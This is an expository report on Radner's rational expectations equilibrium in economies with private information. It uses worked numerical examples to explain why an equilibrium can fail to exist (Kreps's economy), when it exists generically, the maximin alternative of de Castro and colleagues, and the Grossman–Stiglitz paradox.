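# Radner's rational expectations equilibrium: why it can fail to exist under asymmetric information, and the maximin alternative

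## Trading when some people know more than others: the basic concepts

Rational expectations equilibrium describes markets where traders have different private information and also learn from prices. It consists of a rule linking prices to circumstances and a division of the goods. In equilibrium, every trader does as well as she can given her private information and what she infers from prices, and supply equals demand in all circumstances. The economist Roy Radner gave the concept its standard form in 1979. The underlying idea appeared earlier, in Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices carry scattered knowledge from the people who have it to the people who don't.

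Radner's rational expectations equilibrium assumes Bayesian traders, who attach a probability to everything they are unsure of and maximise expected utility given what they know. Some quite ordinary economies of this sort have no equilibrium. De Castro, Pesce and Yannelis (2019), in *A new approach to the rational expectations equilibrium*, proposed a version with more cautious traders, in which an equilibrium always exists under mild assumptions. Both versions modify the textbook market equilibrium.

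In an exchange economy nobody produces anything. Each trader starts with some goods, her endowment, and has a utility function that ranks bundles of goods. She sells her endowment at the going prices and buys the best bundle she can afford with the proceeds. Prices are in Walrasian equilibrium, named after Léon Walras, when the traders' choices add up to exactly the goods available. Suppose one trader owns 3 loaves and 1 cheese, another owns 1 loaf and 3 cheeses, and both have utility √(loaves × cheeses). At a price of one loaf per cheese, each wants 2 loaves and 2 cheeses. This uses up all the goods and raises each trader's utility from about 1.73 to 2. Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie made this model rigorous in 1954. Under standard assumptions an equilibrium exists, and no reallocation of its goods can make one trader better off without making another worse off.

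### Adding states and private information

A state describes everything uncertain that matters to the traders, and exactly one state is true. Endowments can vary with the state, as harvests do. Utility can too, since an umbrella is worth more to its owner in the rain.

A partition describes what a trader knows by dividing the states into groups. She can tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. Glycopantis and Yannelis's *Equilibrium concepts in differential information economies* uses an example with three states, a, b and c, to which this report adds a story about grain. Trader 1 harvests 5 units in a and b and nothing in c. Trader 2 harvests 5 units in a and c and nothing in b. Each sees only her own harvest, so Trader 1's partition is {a, b}, {c}, and Trader 2's is {a, c}, {b}. If a is the true state, Trader 1 knows "a or b" and Trader 2 knows "a or c". Together they could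 work out that it is a, but neither can alone.

If traders shared all their information, each state would be an ordinary economy with its own market equilibrium. This benchmark is the full-information equilibrium, also called the ex post Walrasian equilibrium.

### Contracts before the harvest: Radner's 1968 equilibrium

Radner's first model of a market with private information, from 1968, gives prices no role in spreading information. Traders sign contracts for delivery in each state before anyone learns anything about which state will occur. Each trader has one budget across all the states, so she can sell grain in one state to pay for grain in another. Her consumption must be measurable with respect to her information, which means she must consume the same bundle in all states she cannot tell apart. Allen and Jordan (1998) write in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* that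 this restricts trade to events that both sides can observe.

The grain economy shows how tight that restriction is. Suppose the three states are equally likely and utility is the square root of the grain consumed. Both traders would like insurance against a failed harvest. But Trader 1 cannot tell b from a, so she cannot promise a unit in b only and has to hand it over in both. Trader 2 likewise has to hand over a unit in both a and c. Trader 1 therefore gives Trader 2 a unit in b and receives one in c, but in a both traders hand over a unit and neither receives one. If they can throw grain away, an equilibrium exists in which Trader 1 consumes 4, 4 and 1 units in states a, b and c, and Trader 2 consumes 4, 1 and 4. Two units are wasted in state a, but each trader's expected utility still rises from about 1.49 to 1.67. Glycopantis and Yannelis show that if the traders cannot throw grain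 away, no such equilibrium exists at any non-negative prices.

In Radner's 1979 concept, trade happens later, after each trader has received her private information, and she must pay for what she buys in the state that has occurred. This rules out trade in the grain economy. If state b occurs, Trader 1 has 5 units and would have liked to exchange one for grain in c, but c has not happened and there is no second good to swap for. Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005), in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, prove more generally that with one good per state and traders who always want more of it, every rational expectations equilibrium leaves everyone with her endowment. The interesting cases therefore need at least two goods, or an asset and money.

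### Learning from prices

Traders can use prices to infer what others know, as well as to see what a good costs. Radner motivates this idea with people who trade repeatedly in the same market and notice that prices move with information they don't have. When they begin to trade on this pattern, their trades change it.

In a simple example, an asset is worth either 10 or 20, with equal odds. Trader 1 knows which, but Trader 2 does not. Each trader buys one unit for every point by which her expected value exceeds the price, and sells one unit for every point by which it falls short. At first Trader 2 expects 15, so the market clears at 12.5 when the asset is worth 10 and at 17.5 when it is worth 20. Trader 2 loses money in both cases, because she buys 2.5 units when the asset is worth 10 and sells 2.5 units when it is worth 20.

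After enough market days, she notices that a price of 12.5 always means the asset is worth 10. The next time she sees 12.5, she tries to sell, as does Trader 1. There are no buyers, so the price has to fall, and the relationship stops holding because she learned it and traded on it. The rule "the price is 10 when the asset is worth 10, and 20 when it is worth 20" does continue to hold. When Trader 2 sees 10, she infers a worth of 10 and doesn't want to trade. Trader 1 doesn't want to trade either, so the market clears at 10, as the rule predicts. A price rule that still holds when traders know it and act on it is a self-fulfilling price function, and Radner requires an equilibrium to have one. In *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Radner (1979) stresses that traders need a model of how prices depend on information and that this dependence results from their own behaviour, hence "rational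 expectations".

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied forecasts that alter what they forecast in 1954, and Allen and Jordan trace the later work back to them. (The term "rational expectations" comes from John Muth's 1961 article.) Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct forecast exists if everything responds smoothly, but learning from prices is not smooth. If the price is 3 in one state and 3.0001 in another, traders can tell the states apart as well as if the prices were 3 and 300. If the price is 3 in both, they can't tell them apart from the price at all. Demand can therefore jump when the prices become equal, so a self-fulfilling price function may not exist, as David Kreps showed in 1977 with a two-person economy.

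### The definition

A price function p assigns to each state s a list of prices p(s), one for each good. Traders know the function and see the resulting prices. Grouping the states that have the same prices gives a partition, σ(p), which is the information anyone could extract from the prices alone. Trader i combines this with her own partition Fᵢ. Her combined information Gᵢ puts two states in the same group only if neither her private information nor the prices separate them.

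Suppose the price in the grain economy's three states were 1 in a, 2 in b and 1 in c. If Trader 1 knows only that the state is a or b, she learns which from the price. Her own information combined with the price is therefore {a}, {b}, {c}. Trader 2 already knows whether the state is b, so she learns nothing from the price.

Within a group E of states she cannot separate, a Bayesian trader ranks a consumption plan x by its conditional expected utility,

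V(x | E) = Σ u(s, x(s)) · π(s)/π(E), summed over the states s in E,

where π(s) is the probability she gave to state s at the outset and π(E) is the total probability of the group. With prior odds of one half, a quarter and a quarter on a, b and c, a trader who has narrowed things down to "a or b" gives a two thirds and b one third.

A Bayesian rational expectations equilibrium, or REE, is a price function p and an allocation x for which three conditions hold:

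1. Each trader's bundle xᵢ(s) is the same in all states that her combined information Gᵢ leaves together (measurability).
2. In every state s, her plan has the highest conditional expected utility, given Gᵢ, among the plans that satisfy condition 1 and that she can afford: p(s)·xᵢ(s) ≤ p(s)·eᵢ(s), where eᵢ(s) is her endowment.
3. In every state the bundles add up to the total endowment.

In a rational expectations equilibrium, each trader combines her private information with what she can deduce from the price, then demands the best bundle within her budget, and total demand equals the goods available. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982) point out in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games* that prices both determine what a trader can afford and give her information. In an ordinary market equilibrium, they only determine what she can afford.

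The standard model also requires a trader's endowment to be measurable with respect to her information, meaning that it is the same in all states she can't distinguish. Otherwise she could tell the states apart by looking at her endowment. The price is the same across those states by construction, so she faces one budget and picks one bundle. She knows what she is buying, but she may not know how much she will enjoy it, because her utility can differ between those states.

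If a trader's utility is the same in all the states she can't tell apart, and she has a single favourite bundle in any budget, measurability holds automatically. The condition restricts her when her tastes depend on something she can't see. Without it, a Bayesian could plan a different bundle for each state, and would choose the ideal one for each, as if she could tell the states apart. De Castro and colleagues prove that the result is the full-information equilibrium. Private information would then no longer affect the outcome, which defeats the purpose of modelling it.

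Economists classify equilibria by how much traders can learn from the price. A price function is fully revealing if every trader can work out the whole state by combining the price with what she already knew. It is non-revealing if no trader learns anything from the price, and partially revealing in all other cases. The 1, 2, 1 prices above are partially revealing because Trader 1 learns something from them and Trader 2 does not. In the grain economy only a constant price is non-revealing, since at least one trader would learn something from any variation.

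Definitions of "fully revealing" differ slightly. De Castro and colleagues require the price alone to distinguish all the states, whereas Glycopantis and Yannelis require only that each trader ends up knowing the state. If Trader 2's partition were {a}, {b, c} instead, the 1, 2, 1 prices would let both traders identify every state, even though the price is the same in a and c. Under either definition, a fully revealing REE coincides with the full-information equilibrium, because traders who know the state have no uncertainty left.

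In Radner's own 1979 model, traders receive signals about how likely various payoffs are, and the partitions divide the possible combinations of signals. A trader who knew everybody's signal would still not know what the asset will pay. When Radner proves that prices reveal everything, he means that they reveal all the signals. Later work, from Beth Allen's 1981 paper to de Castro and colleagues, mostly uses partitions of the states themselves, so someone with all the information knows the state.

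### Traders who plan for the worst

All of this assumes that a trader can assign a probability to each state. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment casts doubt on that assumption. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. A bet pays 100 dollars if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but strictly prefer betting on urn A. No probability of drawing black from urn B is consistent with these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than black from B must think black is less than 50% likely in B. The same reasoning applies to red, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Uncertainty to which a person does not attach a single probability is called ambiguity.

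Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give a decision rule that allows for this preference. The person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so she considers a set of them. She computes the expected utility of a bet under each probability in the set and ranks the bet by the lowest result. They also show which assumptions about choice lead to this rule. The distinctive assumption is a taste for hedging, meaning that if she is indifferent between two bets, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. This is sensible for urn B because tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back makes the chance of winning one half, whatever the urn contains.

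How cautious the maximin rule makes a trader depends on the size of the set of probabilities she considers. Suppose she cannot tell state a from state b. A bold plan gives her utility 10 in a and 2 in b, and a steady plan gives 5 in both. If the states are equally likely, the bold plan has an expected utility of 6, so a Bayesian takes it. If she thinks only that the probability of a is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case for the bold plan is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and she still takes it. If the range widens to between 0.25 and 0.75, the worst case drops to 4, and she switches to the steady plan. Under complete ignorance, she allows every probability from 0 to 1, and the bold plan is worth only 2, its utility in the worst state.

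De Castro and colleagues assume that traders are completely ignorant in this sense about the states they can't rule out (their paper uses "maxmin" where others write "maximin"). This is a strong assumption, because such a trader ignores the odds and would turn down the bold plan even if b were a one-in-a-million event. Gilboa and Schmeidler's general rule doesn't require anyone to ignore the odds completely.

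The Bayesian strictly prefers a plan that gives utility 9 in a and 5 in b to the steady plan. The worst-case trader, being completely ignorant of the probabilities, ranks the two equally because both guarantee her 5. Before she learns the state, she is therefore indifferent between many plans that differ only in the better state, even if she would be happier afterwards to have got 9. De Castro and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to force her bundles in a and b to be equal. Their maximin REE drops measurability, so she can be given whichever of the equally ranked plans makes supply meet demand.

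## Kreps's two-person economy, where no Bayesian equilibrium exists

Measurability becomes a real constraint when two traders have to divide a fixed supply of goods. In *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria*, Kreps (1977) constructed an economy with two traders and two states in which no price function meets all three conditions of a Bayesian REE. ("Fulfilled expectations" was an early name for rational expectations.) De Castro and colleagues attach his name to two versions of this economy. One has a risky asset, and they present it as his own. The other has two ordinary goods and takes less arithmetic.

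### Two goods and two states

The two states are equally likely. Each trader owns 1.5 units each of goods x and y in both states, so nobody can learn the state from her endowment. Trader 1 knows the state and Trader 2 doesn't. Trader 1's utility is log x + y in state 1 and 2 log x + y in state 2. Trader 2's is 2 log x + y in state 1 and log x + y in state 2, so in each state one trader values x more than the other does.

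With utility a log x + y, a little more x adds a/x per unit and a little more y adds 1 per unit. A trader therefore buys x until a/x equals the price of x measured in units of y, and spends whatever she has left on y. If r is the price of y divided by the price of x, she buys a·r units of x. (This assumes she has money left for y, which she does at every price that matters below.)

| Demand for x | State 1 | State 2 |
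|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | r | 2r |
| Trader 2, if she knows the state | 2r | r |
| Trader 2, if she doesn't | 1.5r | 1.5r |
| Total, if Trader 2 knows the state | 3r | 3r |
| Total, if she doesn't | 2.5r | 3.5r |

The supply of x is 3 units in both states. Since there are only two states, r either differs between them or it doesn't.

If the price r differs between the two states, trader 2 can infer the state from it, so total demand is 3r in both states. Total demand equals 3 only if r = 1, so r must be 1 in both states, which is a contradiction.

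Suppose instead that r is the same in both states. Trader 2 then learns nothing from it, and her expected utility is ½(2 log x + y) + ½(log x + y) = 1.5 log x + y, so she demands 1.5r units of x in either state. Total demand for x is 2.5r in state 1, which equals the supply of 3 at r = 1.2, and 3.5r in state 2, which equals 3 at r = 6/7. No single r therefore clears the market in both states.

So there is no equilibrium. To see the circle in it, imagine the two of them meeting in the market day after day, with Trader 2 at first paying no attention to what prices might tell her. A unit of x costs about 0.83 units of y in state 1 and 1.17 in state 2. Eventually she notices that x is cheap exactly when she likes it most. She starts ordering more on the cheap days and less on the dear ones, which pushes the price up to 1 in state 1 and down to 1 in state 2. Now the price is 1 every day and she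 can't learn anything from it, so she goes back to ordering the same amount every day, and the prices separate again. The market for the asset worth 10 or 20 settled down because the prices still differed after the uninformed trader had learned from them. Here her learning removes the difference that she learned from. (The model itself contains no days and no adjustment. It describes only resting points, and this economy doesn't have one.)

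This result does not depend on the even odds. If state 1 has probability π, an uninformed Trader 2 orders (1 + π)r units, and total demand is (2 + π)r in one state and (3 + π)r in the other, which are never equal.

The market fails even though both traders could gain from trade. If both knew the state, they would trade at a price of 1. The trader who values x more would end up with 2 units of x and 1 of y, and the other with 1 of x and 2 of y. Trader 1's utility would rise from about 1.91 to 2 in state 1 and from about 2.31 to 2.39 in state 2, and Trader 2 would gain the same amounts with the states reversed.

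The nonexistence result depends on fixing the scale of prices. Only relative prices affect what people can afford, so prices of 1 and 1 give the same budget as prices of 2 and 2. If the price function could assign the first pair to state 1 and the second to state 2, Trader 2 would learn the state from the price level, even though the level has nothing to do with scarcity. The full-information trades would then clear the market, and an equilibrium would exist. Economists rule this out by fixing the scale, for instance by requiring prices to add up to one, as Beth Allen did in her 1981 paper.

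### The version with a risky asset

In the financial version there is a riskless asset, which costs 1 and pays 1, and a risky asset, which costs p. The risky asset's payoff is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 4 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Trader 1 knows which mean applies but not what the asset will pay. Both traders get utility −e^(−c) from final consumption c.

With this utility function and normal payoffs, maximising expected utility means maximising expected consumption minus half its variance. A trader who knows the mean m and ends up holding h units expects to make m − p on each, and her consumption has variance h². She maximises h(m − p) − h²/2, so she chooses h = m − p.

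Trader 1 starts with none of the risky asset. Trader 2 starts with 2 units in state 1 and 4 units in state 2. If both know the state, the market clears in state 1 when 2(4 − p) = 2 and in state 2 when 2(5 − p) = 4. The price is 3 in both states, because the larger supply in state 2 exactly offsets the asset's better prospects, so the price can't reveal the state.

If the price is the same in both states, Trader 1 buys 4 − p units in state 1 and 5 − p in state 2. Trader 2 is the only seller, so she would have to sell one unit more in state 2. But she has the same information in both states, so she has to place the same order in both. This step requires only that she choose a single quantity, however she weighs up the uncertainty.

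Trader 2's endowment is 2 units in one state and 4 in the other, which violates the standard model's requirement that a trader's endowment be measurable with respect to her private information. If she observed her endowment before trading, she would learn the state, so everyone would be informed and a price of 3 would clear the market in both states. De Castro and colleagues allow such endowments by letting a trader's endowment, like her consumption, depend on a state that she learns only after trading.

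The example still works without this feature. Suppose the extra 2 units in state 2 go to Trader 1, who knows the state anyway, so that Trader 2 always starts with 2. Total supply is unchanged, so the full-information price is still 3 in both states. At any price p common to both states, Trader 1 now wants to buy 4 − p units in state 1 and 3 − p in state 2. Trader 2's order is the same in each state, so the market cannot clear in both. At a price of 3, if the states are equally likely, Trader 2 would hold about 1.23 units and sell 0.77, while Trader 1 wants to buy 1 unit in state 1 and none in state 2. The shortage in state 1 pushes the price up and the glut in state 2 pushes it down, so Trader 2 can again tell the states apart.

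Both versions give the traders a reason to trade besides their information. In the first they have different tastes, and in the second they have risk to share. Without such a reason, the economy would be a poor counterexample, because the market can settle at a price where nobody trades, as it did for the asset worth 10 or 20. Economists call trade motivated purely by differences in information "pure speculation", and Jean Tirole, in his 1982 work on speculation, credits Kreps with showing that it can't occur in a static rational expectations model.

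### Which assumptions cause the failure

Most of the assumptions are standard. The utility functions are smooth and increasing, with diminishing returns to x, and in the goods version the endowments are positive and constant. Each state taken alone is a textbook economy with exactly one equilibrium.

The first unusual feature of the example is that Trader 2's tastes depend on something she can't see. If her utility were 1.5 log x + y in both states, an equilibrium would exist. The price of x would be 0.83 in state 1 and 1.17 in state 2, so she would learn the state from the price, but she would order 1.5r whatever she knew. De Castro and colleagues prove more generally that a Bayesian REE exists if every trader owns some of every good, has a single best bundle in any budget, and has a utility function and an endowment that vary only with things she can observe. The full-information prices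 are then always equilibrium prices. Even if they are equal in two states that a trader can't tell apart, her best bundle is the same in both, so measurability holds automatically.

In Kreps's economy, once Trader 1 has taken her share at a price of 1, there are 2 units of x left in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2. For the market to clear, Trader 2 would have to take these different amounts, but measurability requires her to take the same amount in both states because her price and information are the same. De Castro and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable if she is buying a definite quantity, but unnecessary if she is signing a contract whose quantities are settled later. They drop both the restriction and expected utility, and their maximin Trader 2 will accept 2 units in one state and 1 in the other.

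A third assumption is that traders know the price function exactly. Dutta and Morris (1997), in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, point out that this is more demanding than assuming people know today's prices, because the function giving the price in every state reflects the preferences, endowments and technology of everyone in the economy. They split the assumption into two parts, that traders agree with each other about prices and that each of them expects exactly one price in each state.

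Dutta and Morris relax the second part by letting traders think that a state might bring any of several prices, provided each of those prices would clear the market. They construct two-trader economies with a single REE, which is fully revealing, and a continuum of additional equilibria under the looser rule, which are not. Kreps's economy has no equilibrium even under the looser rule. At any price, Trader 1 wants twice as much x in state 2 as in state 1, while Trader 2, who sees the same price, wants the same amount in both states. So no price can clear the market in both states, and every possible price reveals the state. Once Trader 2 knows the state, the price has to be 1 in both states, which is the same contradiction as before.

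An equilibrium does exist if traders' knowledge of prices is slightly vague. Suppose there are many traders of each type, and those of Trader 2's type remember only roughly which price goes with which state. When the two prices are equal, they think each state equally likely, and as the prices move apart, their confidence in the true state rises smoothly towards certainty. If their average confidence is c, x costs (2 + c)/3 in state 1 and (4 − c)/3 in state 2. Say a gap of 0.1 between the prices makes them 85% confident on average. Then the market clears at 0.95 and 1.05, which gives the required gap of 0.1. Some gap will always work as long as confidence changes continuously with it. With exact knowledge, Trader 2's demand jumps as soon as the prices differ, so no gap works. The equilibrium with rough memory is not an REE in Radner's sense, since his traders know the price function perfectly.

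The example assumes that both traders take prices as given, which is unrealistic when each faces only one other trader. But the same contradiction arises with a thousand identical copies of each trader, because every demand and supply grows a thousandfold.

Because traders take prices as given, Trader 1's knowledge can reach Trader 2 only through the price, and she would like Trader 2 to have it. When Trader 2 stays ignorant, the price of x is too low in state 1, where Trader 1 sells it, and too high in state 2, where she buys it. If she could tell Trader 2 the state and be believed, telling the truth would get her the full-information utilities of 2 and 2.39. Lying would move the price so far against her that she would do best not to trade, which would leave her with 1.91 or 2.31. Talking would therefore solve the problem, but the model doesn't allow it. Balder and Yannelis's (2009) *Bayesian–Walrasian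 equilibria* attributes non-existence mainly to what the equilibrium concept assumes traders do, which is strange because their own orders determine the price they learn from.

Economies that have an REE can satisfy all of these assumptions too. In Kreps's economy they rule out an equilibrium because the full-information prices are exactly equal in two states that Trader 2 needs to tell apart. If her weight on log x in state 1 were 2.01 instead of 2, x would cost about 1.003 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. She could then infer the state from the price, and an equilibrium would exist. Radner concluded that such coincidences almost never occur in a market with finitely many signals, but Jerry Green found an example, also in 1977, that doesn't depend on a coincidence.

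## Radner's asset market, where non-existence is an accident

Radner studied a market in assets rather than goods, and found that an equilibrium fails to exist there only by coincidence. His first example has two traders, two assets and two states. Only Trader 1 knows the state. A trader who holds x units of the first asset and y of the second has utility a log x + (1 − a) log y, where the weight a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. She therefore spends the share a of her wealth on the first asset, whatever the prices are. If she doesn't know the state, she uses the expected value of a.

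Let each trader start with one unit of each asset, and scale the prices so that they add up to 1. Each trader's wealth is then 1. If the first asset costs q, a trader with weight a wants a/q units of it. The total supply is two units, so q must equal the average of the two traders' weights. Suppose the states are equally likely and the weights are as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
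| Trader 1's weight | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Trader 2's weight, if she knows the state | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Trader 2's weight, if she doesn't | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Price of the first asset, if both know the state | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Price of the first asset, if only Trader 1 does | 0.375 | 0.525 |

Radner calls the prices in the fourth row "full communication" prices. Those in the last row are "unsophisticated", because Trader 2 uses only her prior information and doesn't try to learn from the price. This economy has no REE, for the same reason as Kreps's: the prices in the two states are equal if Trader 2 learns the state from them and different if she doesn't. Zame's *Information and Markets* (2006) presents the same case with weights of two thirds and one third, where the full-information price is one half in both states.

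If Trader 2's weight in state 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.62, the full-information prices become 0.46 and 0.45. Because the prices differ, Trader 2 can infer the state from them, and the market clears at these prices. The economy now has a fully revealing REE. Trader 2 holds 1.35 units of the first asset when it costs 0.46 and only 0.67 units when it costs 0.45, because the price affects her demand almost entirely through what it reveals about the state.

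### Two price comparisons and four cases

Whether an REE exists in this example depends on two comparisons. A fully revealing REE exists if the full-information prices differ between the states. A non-revealing one exists if the unsophisticated prices are the same in both. Radner sets out the combinations in a two-by-two table.

| | Unsophisticated prices differ | Unsophisticated prices equal |
|---|---|---|
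| **Full-information prices differ** | One REE, fully revealing | Two REEs, one fully revealing and one non-revealing |
| **Full-information prices equal** | No REE | One REE, non-revealing |

(Radner numbers the cells. The one with two equilibria is II in his table, though his text once calls it IV.)

The cell with two equilibria is odd because the price can reveal the state even though the informed trader's demand does not depend on it. Suppose Trader 1, who alone knows the state, has a weight of 0.4 in both states, while Trader 2's weight is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. If Trader 2 expects the price to carry no information, it is 0.425 in both states and she is right. If she expects a price of 0.5 in state 1 and 0.35 in state 2, she is also right. In this second equilibrium, the price differs across states only because Trader 2's demand does, and her demand differs only because the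 price does. Radner's definition allows this because it requires only that the price function be self-fulfilling and sets no condition on how information gets into the price.

Radner compares the sizes of the cells by counting dimensions. An economy of this kind has four weights, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The full-information prices are equal only if the two traders' weights have the same sum in both states. The unsophisticated prices are equal only if Trader 1 has the same weight in both states. Each condition is one equation, so the economies that satisfy it form a three-dimensional set. Both conditions hold only if neither trader's weight depends on the state, and those economies form a two-dimensional set. The remaining cell, with a single fully revealing REE, is four-dimensional.

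So the economies without an REE form a surface with no thickness in the space of possible weights. Four weights picked at random would have no chance of landing on it, and from any point on it, an arbitrarily small change to the weights in almost any direction would give an economy that has an REE.

### The general theorem

Radner's general model has any finite number of traders and assets. Each trader receives a private signal from a finite set of possible signals. The list of all traders' signals, called the joint signal, determines the probabilities of the assets' payoffs. Radner treats these probabilities as the parameters of the economy. He proves that, except for parameters in a set whose closure has measure zero, there is an REE whose prices reveal the joint signal to every trader.

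The assumptions must guarantee three things for the proof to work. First, an ordinary equilibrium exists whenever all the traders know the joint signal, which follows from textbook conditions on utilities and endowments. Second, demand varies smoothly with prices and probabilities. Third, small changes in the probabilities can move total demand for the assets in every direction.

Suppose every trader knows the joint signal, and let φ(s) be an equilibrium list of prices for each joint signal s. Now suppose each trader sees only her own signal but knows the function φ. If φ gives a different list of prices for each joint signal, a trader who sees φ(s) can deduce s. She then demands what she demanded when she knew s, so the markets still clear. So φ is self-fulfilling, and an REE exists. Radner avoids the jump in demand that occurs when the price lists for two joint signals become equal, because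 the lists in φ are all different.

It remains to show that φ almost always gives different prices. Suppose there are K assets whose prices we measure in money. Two joint signals s and t can share a list of prices only if

- the K asset markets clear at φ(s) when everyone knows s,
- the K asset markets clear at φ(t) when everyone knows t, and
- the K prices in φ(s) equal the K prices in φ(t).

That makes 3K equations in only 2K unknown prices. If the equations are independent, they can all hold only for a set of probabilities with K fewer dimensions than the whole space. In the two-asset example there is one relative price, so K is 1, and the economies whose full-information prices coincide do form a set with one dimension fewer. Each such set is negligible, and because a finite number of signals makes a finite number of pairs of signals, the sets are still negligible when combined.

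The argument depends on the equations being independent. With one risky asset and money, they are independent because raising the odds of a high payoff at a given price makes every trader want more of the asset, so changing the probabilities always moves total demand. With several assets, one trader might respond to a change in the odds by moving from asset A to asset B while another moves from B to A, and the effects could cancel. Radner assumes the regularity needed for independence (part (b) of his third assumption), but he could not show that this assumption holds generically. The theorem therefore covers almost all probabilities in a market that satisfies the assumption, but it doesn't establish that almost all markets satisfy it.

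In Radner's model, signals matter because they change the probabilities of the payoffs. Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, instead lets utility depend directly on the state, as in Kreps's economy. She allows infinitely many states, but the set of trader characteristics that can occur across states must have a low enough dimension relative to the number of commodities.

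Suppose the state is a single number, such as the temperature. As it rises, the full-information prices trace out a curve. If there are only two relative prices, the curve lies in a plane and can cross itself, so that two temperatures share the same prices. A small change to the curve only moves the crossing. If there are three relative prices, the curve runs through three-dimensional space, where a small change is enough to separate the strands. Allen proves that when her dimension condition holds, completely revealing equilibria exist generically. Any economy that satisfies her assumptions but lacks such an equilibrium is arbitrarily close to economies that have one and keep having one after slight changes.

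### How much "generic" guarantees

A generic result excludes exact coincidences, but near-coincidences are common. In the economy with the weight of 0.62, everything Trader 2 learns comes from a price difference of 0.01. If we draw the four weights uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the two full-information prices are equal with probability zero, but they differ by at most 0.01 about 2.7% of the time. With ten joint signals instead of two states, there are 45 pairs of prices, and the chance that at least one pair is within 0.01 rises to about 70%. With twenty signals, it is nearly certain. An REE still exists in all these economies, but only because the traders can distinguish prices perfectly.

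Suppose Trader 2 notices a price difference only when it is at least 0.02. When she acts as if she knows the state, the prices are 0.46 and 0.45, which look the same to her, so she can't know it. When she acts on her expected weight, which is now also 0.46, the prices are 0.38 and 0.53, and she can tell the states apart. The contradiction is back. It also no longer needs a coincidence, because it affects every economy in a band around the exceptional set. With random weights, about one economy in twenty falls in the band. (If her confidence in the state grows gradually with the price difference, an equilibrium exists again, as it did when the traders in Kreps's economy had a rough memory of past prices.)

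The finite number of signals matters for the same reason. Adding signals puts more prices in the same space, and when a signal can take any value in a range, infinitely many pairs of signals must have different prices. Jordan (1982), in *The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case*, notes that if signals have as many dimensions as prices, there are open sets of economies with no equilibrium.

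The conclusion that prices generically reveal everything also depends on traders expecting exactly one price for each joint signal, an assumption that Dutta and Morris relax. They use the same logarithmic utility and equal endowments, but give each of the two traders a private signal, high or low. The economy below is like theirs, and its four joint signals are equally likely.

| Trader 1's signal, Trader 2's signal | High, high | High, low | Low, high | Low, low |
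|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's weight | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Trader 2's weight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Full-information price | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.49 | 0.305 |
| Chance that the price is 0.50 instead | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The four full-information prices are all different, so there is a fully revealing REE. But suppose both traders believe that the price will sometimes be 0.50, with the probabilities in the last row. When Trader 1 sees 0.50 and has a high signal, she thinks "high, low" is three times as likely as "high, high", so her expected weight is ¼ × 0.80 + ¾ × 0.40 = 0.50. With a low signal it is ¾ × 0.58 + ¼ × 0.26, which is also 0.50. The same is true of Trader 2. At this price, neither trader's demand depends on her signal, and the market clears at 0.50 under every joint signal. The belief that 0.50 can occur is therefore self-fulfilling. The price is 0.50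 half the time, and it then reveals only enough about the joint signal to make each trader's own signal useless to her.

If the weights change slightly, an equilibrium of this kind still exists, with slightly different probabilities and a slightly different price. These equilibria need a source of randomness that picks the price and is correlated with signals that nobody sees in full. Dutta and Morris acknowledge that they have shown only that such beliefs can come true, not that they would.

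### Who would pay for the information?

Radner's traders get their signals free. If they had to pay, his fully revealing equilibrium could fail. For example, the economy with the 0.62 weight has no equilibrium if there are many traders of each type and nobody knows the state at first, but anyone can learn it for 2% of her wealth. If nobody pays, the price is 0.455 in both states. Knowing the state would then be worth about 4.5% of her wealth to a trader of the first type and about 5% to one of the second type, so they would all want to pay. If some pay, the price is about 0.46 in one state and 0.45 in the other, so everyone can infer the state from it, and each trader who paid would have done better to keep her money and look at the price.

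This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Grossman and Stiglitz worked it out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) for a market with a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's return is θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. A share λ of the traders pays. The others know how prices relate to returns and infer what they can from the price.

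They introduce noise to keep the price from revealing everything. The supply x of the risky asset varies at random, and uninformed traders can't see it. A high price might mean that the informed have good news, or it might mean that the asset is scarce. Grossman and Stiglitz show that observing the price is as good as observing

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

where a measures the traders' risk aversion, σ² is the variance of ε and x̄ is the average supply. The second term is the noise. It shrinks as more traders pay, because their combined orders then respond more strongly to θ.

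If supply never varies, the second term is zero whenever any trader pays for information. The value of information therefore drops abruptly to zero as soon as λ is positive, just as Trader 2's information jumps when two prices stop being equal. The model then has no equilibrium if information is cheap enough for someone to buy it when nobody else has. If the variances of θ and ε are both 1, risk aversion is 1 and the safe asset pays no interest, this means a cost below about 0.35.

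With random supply an equilibrium exists, and the share of traders who pay for information adjusts until paying and not paying are equally good. If information costs 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, about 19% of traders pay when the standard deviation of supply is 0.1, but only about 1.9% pay when it is 0.01. The squared correlation between the price and θ is 0.78 either way. Less noise makes the price easier to read, so fewer traders find it worth paying, and the two effects cancel exactly. How informative the price is depends on the cost and quality of the information and on the traders' risk aversion, but not on the amount of noise. Reducing the noise towards zero therefore shrinks the number of informed traders and the volume of trade, without bringing the price closer to being fully revealing.

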